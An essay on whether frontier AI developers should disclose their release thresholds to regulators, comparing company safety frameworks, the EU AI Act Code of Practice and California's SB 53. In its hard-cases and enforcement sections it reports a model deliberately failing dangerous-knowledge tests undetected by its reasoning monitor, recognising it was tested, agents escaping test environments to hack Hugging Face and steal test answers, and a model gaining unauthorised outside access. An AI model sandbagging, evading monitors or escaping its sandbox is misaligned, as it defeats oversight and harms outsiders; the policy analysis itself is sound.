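# Whether AI developers should have to show regulators their criteria for releasing a model

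## What a release threshold is and what disclosing it means

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model before releasing it, then decide whether it is safe enough for the public to use. The best-known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Each has a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. For the most part, each company wrote its own framework, runs its own tests and judges the results itself.

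A release threshold is a developer's internal standard for deciding that a model is safe enough to deploy. The question is whether the law should require developers to show that standard to a regulator. This differs from publishing it, because officials can be legally bound to keep it secret from the developer's rivals. What a developer would have to show is less obvious than the word "threshold" suggests.

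### The five parts

A working release threshold has five parts, and a developer may be candid about one and silent about the next.

A release threshold starts with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger protections or a halt. Developers usually write the capability threshold as a sentence. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's threshold if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice who wants to create a known threat. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes this wording in its comparison of twelve frameworks, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nobody can safely measure that help in full, so the developer needs an indirect measure, often a set of test questions, and a score that counts as reaching the threshold.

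A safeguard standard sets how strong the protections (filters, account checks, monitoring) must be before a model that reaches the threshold can be released. A careful developer also keeps a safety margin between the measured risk and the acceptable limit, because the measurements are rough and tend to be too low. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI released with that model in September, describes the company's capability tests as a lower bound, because more prompting, longer runs or different software around the model could bring out behaviour that the testers did not see.

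Finally, somebody needs the authority to approve the release, perhaps even when the other four parts count against it.

### An invented release decision

In this invented example, a developer called Harrow has a new model. Harrow's capability threshold is the ability to help a person with undergraduate biology grow a known pathogen that the person could not have grown with a search engine. As a proxy for this ability, Harrow tests the model on 200 questions about laboratory procedures that went wrong. The best fifth of practising biologists get at least 60 percent right, and Harrow uses that as its cutoff. Because scores vary between runs and outsiders often get more out of a model than its makers did, Harrow subtracts a margin of 5 points and treats any score of 55 percent or more as reaching the threshold. The model scores 57 percent, so it counts as reaching the threshold.

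So Harrow's safeguard standard applies. It requires the company's filters to stop at least 99 percent of 10,000 harmful test requests. They stop 98.7 percent, letting through 130 requests when the limit is 100. Harrow's safety committee recommends waiting, but the company's rules let the chief executive overrule the committee if she gives written reasons. She releases the model on Tuesday, writing that Harrow bans accounts that repeatedly make harmful requests and that her engineers expect to reach 99 percent within a month.

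Harrow's public framework covers all this in one sentence, in which Harrow promises to release models with high biological capability only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. Harrow has arguably kept that promise, but nobody could learn from it whether the score was 57 or 97, or that the committee lost the argument. Small changes to the undisclosed details also change the outcome substantially. Without the 5-point margin, the model would fall short of the capability threshold and Harrow would owe no special safeguards. If the model had declined to answer ten of the questions and Harrow had counted those as correct, the score would rise from 57 to 62 and the margin would no longer affect the outcome.

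The public sentence is Harrow's published threshold, meaning the release threshold as the developer's public documents describe it. The operative threshold is the standard Harrow actually applied, including the figures of 60, 5 and 99, the counting rules and the chief executive's power to overrule. It also includes exceptions, because if Harrow releases models at 98.7 three times in a row, its real standard is probably not 99.

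### What the current frameworks state

Anthropic's current framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest version listed on a page Anthropic last updated on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). A model crosses the policy's threshold for ordinary biological and chemical weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic names no test score, and writes that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024 it stopped fixing its tests in advance because it said such tests can miss new risks or be triggered too early.

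The policy sets two standards for safeguards. Anthropic promises that its own protections will be at least as robust as the ones it already has. It recommends a higher standard for the industry as a whole, under which developers would need a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too for this threshold, but it declines to commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally and unconditionally. The safety margin is now a matter of judgement, whereas an early version of the policy set a sixfold buffer between the models tested and the capability threshold. Anthropic removed the buffer because, in its view, the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged on its policy page that its tests in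 one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer.

It is clearer who decides. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must also approve.

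The policy's closest thing to a numerical threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace its whole research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. Even this threshold has proved hard to interpret. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a share prospectus on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had stated that this model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, and the words "observe or expect" allow for that. The policy requires outside review when a risk report withholds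 important information from the public and covers a model that crosses this threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on interpretation, and an outsider with the full text could not predict whether a review is due when the company has met the threshold but no single model has.

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its second, is dated April 15, 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. Before release, a model at either level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the framework does not discuss the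 details of OpenAI's capability tests. OpenAI publishes those details in each model's system card, on or after the day of release.

The definition of the Critical level for cyberattacks leaves much room for interpretation. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra. By September 1, it believed Astra had reached the level, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The evidence was mixed. OpenAI's experts watched the model build working attacks on a hardened operating system and, after 41 hours in total, on the official release of a browser. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. Nobody has defined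 how many systems count as "many", so OpenAI had to interpret the definition, and its cautious interpretation seems right.

OpenAI describes the safeguards part of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which holds further details that could help attackers. The internal report informed the recommendation of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient.

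Google DeepMind's framework, in the version 3.0 that METR compared in December 2025, also defines its thresholds qualitatively. A model reaches the first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition doesn't specify how much additional harm counts or how to measure it. The exceptions in METR's comparison are xAI and Magic, whose policies rely much more on benchmark numbers.

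### Hard cases

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, so when a model declines a question about virology, for example, the refusal alone doesn't show whether it could have answered. For the four biology tests behind the High level, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct answers and compared the result with cut-offs based on expert performance.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
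|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The counting rule changed the result on one test, which covers tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up in the lab and rarely write down. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers. Astra cleared three of the four cut-offs with the rule and would have cleared two without it. After the three passes, OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution. The card has no rule for how many cut-offs a model must clear, and OpenAI suspects that two of the three Astra cleared have become too easy to be informative.

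Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this is a value choice presented as a method, because OpenAI decided whether it would rather overrate a dangerous model or underrate it. That is correct, though better methods can solve some of the problem. For biology tests at the Critical level, OpenAI reports results from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual refusals and so leaves much less to interpret. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, uses yet another convention and leaves refusals out of the count, which would give roughly 86 percent on the tacit-knowledge test. The counting rule is therefore part of the threshold in practice, since a regulator who knew only that the cut-off was 80 percent would not know whether to compare it with 63, 86 or 90.

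Astra's release also raised a problem that no cut-off covered. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found this monitoring much less reliable for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to reason under an odd constraint, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in 60.9 percent of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. When they told Astra to deliberately fail questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of cases, compared with nearly all of them for Sol.

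OpenAI asked for evasion in most of these tests, and it relied on other evidence when it released the model. In a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol drew 73. This is real evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had three days with the model, found that Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, so Apollo gave little weight to its own low counts of bad behaviour. If a model can deliberately fail a test without being detected, every score in the table above should also have a wider safety margin.

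Weaker monitoring was clearly a factor in the decision, but it falls outside the three categories of capability that OpenAI's framework tracks: biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement. OpenAI writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it does not state the limit. If OpenAI has set a number, that number is an operative threshold, and a duty to disclose would cover it. If it has not, a regulator who asked would find that out. Martino Lena's argument is stronger here than with the refusals, because an experiment can measure how much monitorability a model has lost but cannot determine how much loss is acceptable.

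Some thresholds depend on what other companies do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully rise, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Anthropic, by contrast, commits to a delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that can automate AI research. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer believes its lead is significant. Both companies publish these conditions, but outsiders cannot see what each company currently believes about its rivals, so they cannot work out which safeguard standard applies today.

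And some developers have very little in writing. METR counted twenty companies that had promised to produce a safety framework and twelve that had published one by December 2025. Among the twelve, it found no capability thresholds in the policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, and the last two had no conditions for halting a release either. Such a company still decides what to release. Its operative threshold is whatever persuades the people in the room, and it may shift from one meeting to the next. A law that only made developers hand over existing criteria would get nothing from a firm like this and a great deal from the firm that writes everything down, which is a poor incentive. So a workable duty to disclose has to include a duty to write something, if only a record of the reasons for each release. (California already obliges large developers to write and publish a framework.)

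### Forms of disclosure

"Disclosure" covers arrangements that differ in who receives the information, when, and in how much detail.

A developer might disclose its release threshold to a regulator, an auditor or the public. Confidential disclosure gives the information to a regulator that is legally bound to keep it secret, while publication makes it available to everyone, including competitors. Disclosure to an auditor falls between the two, since auditors are usually private bodies with a contractual duty of secrecy and some freedom to publish their conclusions. Anthropic's policy on its periodic Risk Reports already gives different readers different levels of access, though it sets no level of access for regulators. The public gets a redacted version with a notice of each redaction, at least 200 employees get the full text, and outside reviewers, when there are any, get nearly everything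 and publish comments on it.

The timing of disclosure also matters. A developer can disclose its threshold before release, at regular intervals, or when someone asks. Anthropic issues Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model, and asks its outside reviewers for comments within 30 days, so a review can arrive when the model is already in use. A regulator that could ask questions only after an accident would see the threshold too late to comment on that release, though it might still learn something about the next one.

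Disclosure also varies in depth. A developer can disclose the criterion alone, or add its reasons, or add the evidence. Harrow's criterion is the set of numbers and the rule on overruling the committee. The reasons would explain why 60 percent marks the danger point and why the chief executive thought 98.7 was close enough. The evidence would be the questions, the transcripts and possibly the model itself, so that the regulator could run its own tests. OpenAI described the Astra decision at three depths, in the few paragraphs of its *Safety overview* (2026), in the full card and in the internal Safeguards Report. Of these, its leadership relied only on the Safeguards Report to judge the safeguards.

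A conclusion is hard to use without the reasons for it. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". Someone who had only that phrase could not check the rating or compare it with another company's "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, by contrast, breaks the judgement into eight claims and argues for each, including the claim that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for something similar at an earlier stage, with structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI would like this documentation to grow into "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

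Compelled disclosure alone lets an official see the threshold but not change it, whereas an approval system bars a developer from releasing a model until an official agrees. With disclosure alone, the official would read about the 98.7 percent, the committee's objection and the chief executive's reasons, and Harrow's model would still go out on Tuesday. Martino Lena's proposal is of this type. The regulator keeps a public list of the points at which developers make value choices, and developers must state what they chose at each but remain free to choose as they like. Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is closer to approval, since third parties would decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are good enough. A legislature can combine disclosure with stronger powers, such as ordering new tests or a withdrawal, or it can require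 disclosure alone. Someone who thinks regulators are not competent to set release thresholds may still want them to read the ones that exist.

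## What current law already requires developers to disclose

The European Union already requires developers to disclose a good deal about their release thresholds, and California requires them to disclose some. Most leading Western developers have promised the European Commission an unredacted account of how they decide that a model is safe enough, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that withhold information. California requires large developers to publish their general approach but lets them redact the sensitive parts. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

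### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers have to assess and reduce the risks of these models, but the Act contains no figure or formula for how much risk is acceptable, so each developer has to work that out for itself.

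The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. The AI Office is the European Commission body that enforces the Act against developers of general-purpose models. Independent experts spent nine months drafting the Code's safety chapter, assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the duties it covers. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs makes a long list of commitments.

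A company that signs the Code must first describe and justify its "systemic risk acceptance criteria" in its safety framework (Measures 1.1 and 4.1). Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, the company defines tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why this method keeps the risk acceptable. The framework also describes in general terms the safeguards required at each tier, estimates when the company's models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and states whether outsiders such as governments influence the decision to proceed.

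The tiers must be "measurable", but this requirement is probably not as strict as the word suggests. The Code doesn't require a test score for each tier, and it lets companies express risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Anthropic's "significantly help" threshold for biological weapons may well qualify, though an official could fairly ask in what sense it is measurable, since Anthropic has not specified in detail which tests would determine whether a model meets it.

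Under Measure 1.4, the company gives the AI Office its unredacted framework, and every update, within five business days of approving it internally. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, so the Office should have the criteria about a week before release.

Then the company applies its criteria to the model, with a safety margin that must allow for tests that miss some of what the model can do, capabilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that users get around. Measure 4.2 lets the company proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Although the company still makes the judgement, this goes a little beyond disclosure, because a signatory that releases a model it has judged too dangerous breaks its promise.

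The company gives its reasons for the decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, the report should include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, with details of the safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It should also explain how the company reached its decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

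Under Measure 7.3, the company also reports all the test results that bear on the risks, how it ran and scored each test, and how the scores compare with those of humans where such a comparison applies. It includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and has to supply more if the Office asks. An official could use this material to see whether a company counted refusals as correct answers, as OpenAI did for Astra. Measure 7.5 covers broader changes in the risks. One of its examples is a model whose written reasoning has become less legible to humans, which is close to the monitoring problem OpenAI found in Astra.

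Under Measure 7.7, a company must give the AI Office access to its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, but it must still send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and the information about broader changes in risk. So if Harrow, the invented developer, had signed the Code, the AI Office could have read on Tuesday why the chief executive thought her model was safe enough, and waited another three weeks for the full test results.

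This order of events makes some sense, because an official most needs the company's reasons, and the company already has them when it decides. But the Code includes no waiting period, so the model could already be in use by the time an official finds those reasons unconvincing.

Later reports may be more useful. A company must update its Model Report when it has reason to think that the justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a material change in what the model can do. It must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. If a change the company plans to make to the model calls for an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

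Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish only summaries of the framework and the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The full versions go to officials whom Article 78 of the Act binds to confidentiality.

### Developers outside the Code

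*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed. Meta did not sign, and Euronews (2026) describes it as the notable exception among leading Western laboratories.

A company that doesn't sign the Code keeps all its duties under the Act. It has to notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and it has to assess and reduce the risks. Annex XI of the Act also requires it to document how it evaluates the model, including its evaluation criteria and metrics, and to provide that documentation if the AI Office asks. It doesn't have to follow the Code's fixed contents and deadlines for the framework and the Model Report. But Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories should expect to receive more requests for information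 and to provide more detail. The Code itself states that adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The most important power for both groups is in Article 91 of the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to draw up and for any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

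Article 91 almost certainly covers release criteria, although it doesn't mention them. The Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to reduce the risks, and an official can hardly assess whether it has done so without knowing what the developer counted as enough. The article also covers unwritten information. If a company decides by discussion and keeps poor minutes, the Commission can still ask what the cut-off was, who objected and why the objection failed. The company could argue that a particular detail isn't necessary for assessing compliance. That argument might work for some commercial details of the release, but it would be hard to make for the safety margin.

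The other powers go further than disclosure. Christoph explains that under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it has received is insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including source code. Under Article 93, it can require a company to comply with its obligations, add safeguards, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company can instead offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

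The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Article 101 applies the same maximum to companies that refuse to supply information or access, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for those refusals. Christoph estimates that 3 percent of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion.

The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal talks with developers. It keeps fines and its other formal powers for cases in which these talks are not enough. The AI Office may therefore get much of what it knows about release thresholds from conversations that leave little public record.

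### The first formal requests

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Mätzler's firm saw the process firsthand because it represents model developers in the EU. Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". The Office also asked developers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55, which covers risk assessment and mitigation.

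Press accounts differ on which companies received which questions. According to a Commission spokesman cited in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), more than 30 companies had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the figure of 30 for companies that received questions about copyright, and reports that only some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions. Euractiv's account is closer to Mätzler's. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had left some companies out because it had been in close dialogue with them for months.

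Virkkunen said the Commission's safety questions were about how companies stop humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they take account of outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. None of them concerns release criteria, although the one about outside recommendations comes close, because Measure 7.2 of the Code covers whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to proceed. In October, Virkkunen again listed security, external evaluation and monitoring.

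There is no public evidence that the AI Office has used its formal powers to ask a developer what it considers safe enough to release. The Office may have had no reason to ask, because signatories should already have sent their criteria in the framework and the Model Report. If so, the Office's knowledge of release thresholds still depends on what companies chose to write in those documents.

Voluntary disclosure did not satisfy the Office on other matters. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI,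 Anthropic* (2026), the Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. A legal duty doesn't guarantee disclosure either. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one, and the company then risks a fine for failing to reply.

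### Models used only inside a company

A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Staff can use the model to write code, run experiments or help train the next model. The decision to allow this also calls for a threshold, but European law is much less clear about internal use than about release.

The Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Under its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, a company also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service. The recitals exempt purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not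 affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of answers to common questions, this exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

Apollo Research uses these passages to argue that the Act already covers internal deployment at the leading companies. Staff there rarely use a model on its own, but within a system that gives it tools and permissions. On this reading, a company that builds such a system has placed the model on the market. Apollo finds the opposite reading unpersuasive. That reading is based on the Act's scope provision, which doesn't mention "putting into service" when it refers to general-purpose models.

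Apollo's argument is good when a company runs the system in Europe. It is weaker when a company runs the system only for employees in San Francisco, because under the Act a system is put into service for a company's own use only if that use is in the Union. This limit matters a great deal because most of the companies in question are American.

The Commission's statements don't settle whether these duties apply before a model is released. It told Soares that they apply across a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, in remarks reproduced in Bot Mutiny, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official made an exception for a model that escapes its tests and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, considers even that exception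 a stretch and says the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that using these powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

The two official statements can be reconciled. A company that intends to sell a model in Europe has to manage the model's risks from the start of training, and the Commission can examine the company's record of doing so once the model is on the market. But the Commission has no clear right to see the release criteria for a model that a company does not put on the market.

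The Code fills part of the gap for its signatories. Measure 4.2 covers decisions to continue developing a model, sell it or use it, and the Code's definition of "use" includes use by the company itself. The framework that the AI Office receives should therefore contain criteria for internal use. But the company only has to submit the Model Report, which contains its reasons and test results, when it puts a model on the market. Until then, the Office may get a preview from the report on an earlier model, which has to describe in general terms how the company plans to develop that earlier model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ.

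### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, addresses internal use more directly but requires less in nearly every other area. Its main duties are in section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code. The heavier ones apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power.

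Such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, which even a thirty-page document could do without containing a cut-off. One subject is defining and assessing the thresholds the company uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include applying safeguards, using outside assessors, and reviewing both the risk assessments and the safeguards when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Harrow's single public sentence would probably not meet this requirement, since it leaves out most of the ten subjects.

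By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders took part. A system card can serve as this report. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A large developer violates the statute if it breaks its own published framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A company that publishes a pass mark of 99 percent for its filters therefore breaks the law if it releases a model at 98.7 percent. It would face very little legal risk if it had promised only "sufficient" safeguards. This gives developers a reason to keep their criteria vague, and the law does little to require precision.

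Companies can also redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The section does not require them to give that information to anyone, so no official routinely receives it. The state's attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation, since a duty to keep it would make little sense otherwise.

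The retention rule also applies only to information that a company redacted from a published document. If Harrow had written the 99 percent figure into its framework and redacted it, it would have to keep the figure for five years. Harrow never put the figure in the framework, so this rule does not require Harrow to keep it.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. California therefore regularly receives information about models that may never reach the market, while the EU does not. But a developer can report in its summary that the risk is low without revealing what level of risk it would have considered too high.

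New York and Illinois have followed with their own laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to be much closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois passed its law in 2026. John Bailey compares the three states' laws in an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

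### Who sees which part

The table shows how the EU and California rules apply to the five parts of a release threshold when a company places a model on the market. "On request" means the AI Office can demand the information under Article 91 but does not receive it automatically.

| Part of the threshold | AI Office, if the developer signed the Code | AI Office, if it did not | The public in the EU, under the Code | The public and officials in California |
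|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Full description and justification | On request | Summary, where necessary | General approach, with redactions |
| Test and cut-off | Results and scoring methods; cut-off if the criteria include one | On request | High-level results, where necessary | Summary of results |
| Safeguard standard | General description for each tier; details of the safeguards actually used | On request | High-level description of safeguards, where necessary | General approach, with redactions |
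| Safety margin | Details for each model | On request | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Who decides, and overrides | Account of how the company made each decision | On request | No specific duty | General governance practices |

None of these rules requires a developer to disclose the threshold it actually uses to decide whether to release a model. The Code comes closest, because an official could reconstruct most of that threshold by reading a signatory's framework together with its Model Report.

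The disclosure requirements are weakest on the safeguard standard. The framework needs only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier, and the Model Report describes those in place, how they meet the Code's requirements and what their limits are. Harrow could truthfully report that its filters stop 98.7 percent of harmful requests and explain why that is robust enough, but the Code does not clearly require it to disclose that its own pass mark was 99 percent.

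It is less clear whether a company must disclose that it overrode its safety committee. Measure 7.2 requires a description of how the company made its decision, and a description that left out the committee's objection would be a poor one. But the measure mentions only input from outside the company, so a cautious lawyer might well conclude that "the chief executive approved the release after an internal review" was enough.

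The exceptions are the hardest to see because they show up only across several releases. The Code requires a signatory to assess, at least once a year after a release, how well it has followed its framework, and to cover every instance in which it did not, with the reasons. If Harrow had released three models at 98.7 percent, the pattern ought to appear in this assessment. But Measure 1.4 requires the company to send the AI Office only the framework and its updates, and does not mention the assessment.

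The Office can ask for all of this. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their "key decisions" and show them on request, and Article 91 applies to non-signatories too. But an official has to think to ask, and the Model Report for Harrow's third release would give them little reason to ask what had happened with the first two.

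## The argument that regulators need to see the threshold

The AI Office can demand nearly every part of a release threshold, while California's officials routinely receive very little of one. The argument for making developers hand over the whole threshold has four premises:

1. A release decision puts people outside the company at risk.
2. Outsiders cannot work out the operative threshold from public documents, test results or what happens after a release.
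3. A regulator that sees the threshold can compare developers, notice changes and act.
4. No less intrusive measure does the same work.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) offers some support for each premise. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. The report takes no position on any particular law. It often favours publication over confidential disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice harms first. But it accepts that developers could give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk, as long as officials keep it secure. It therefore supports the premises more firmly than the conclusion.

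### Risk to people outside the company

Bommasani and colleagues argue that nobody can meaningfully "opt out" of the effects of widely used AI systems on society, whereas drivers can remove much of their own risk by wearing a seat belt. If an AI-assisted attack shuts down a hospital's computers, the patients may never have used the model involved.

The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real case of harm to outsiders. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026), the OpenAI models involved were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But the harm happened during testing, so the case is only indirect evidence about release. If anything, it suggests that the premise should also cover a developer's decisions about testing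 and internal use.

One could object that nearly every manufacturer puts outsiders at some risk, and that the law doesn't usually require manufacturers to show regulators their internal criteria. Outsiders also benefit from AI, and experts disagree about how likely severe harm is.

The comparison with other manufacturers supports the case for disclosure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes how the US government crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The public has little need for a carmaker's private criteria when the government has set its own. For AI, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, so its criteria are often the only ones. The benefits of AI are a good reason not to set the threshold too strictly, but they don't affect whether an official should see it.

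### What outsiders can infer

Companies can know much more about a product's risks than they tell the public. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of ExxonMobil, whose researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly decline to attribute the same motives to AI companies. The example shows that a gap between internal and public knowledge can last for decades, but it is not evidence that AI developers are lying.

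Kwon and Casper (2026) describe a similar gap in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They point out that California and New York require summaries of developers' assessments of internal use but not the underlying data, and give officials no independent way to check the summaries. But the paper is mainly about models that companies use only internally, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a released model is easier to observe because users, researchers, journalists and competitors examine it.

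A good objection to this argument is that developers already publish their frameworks, anyone can test a released model, and the public cares how dangerous the model is, regardless of the threshold its developer chose. OpenAI even published its four biology cut-offs for Astra.

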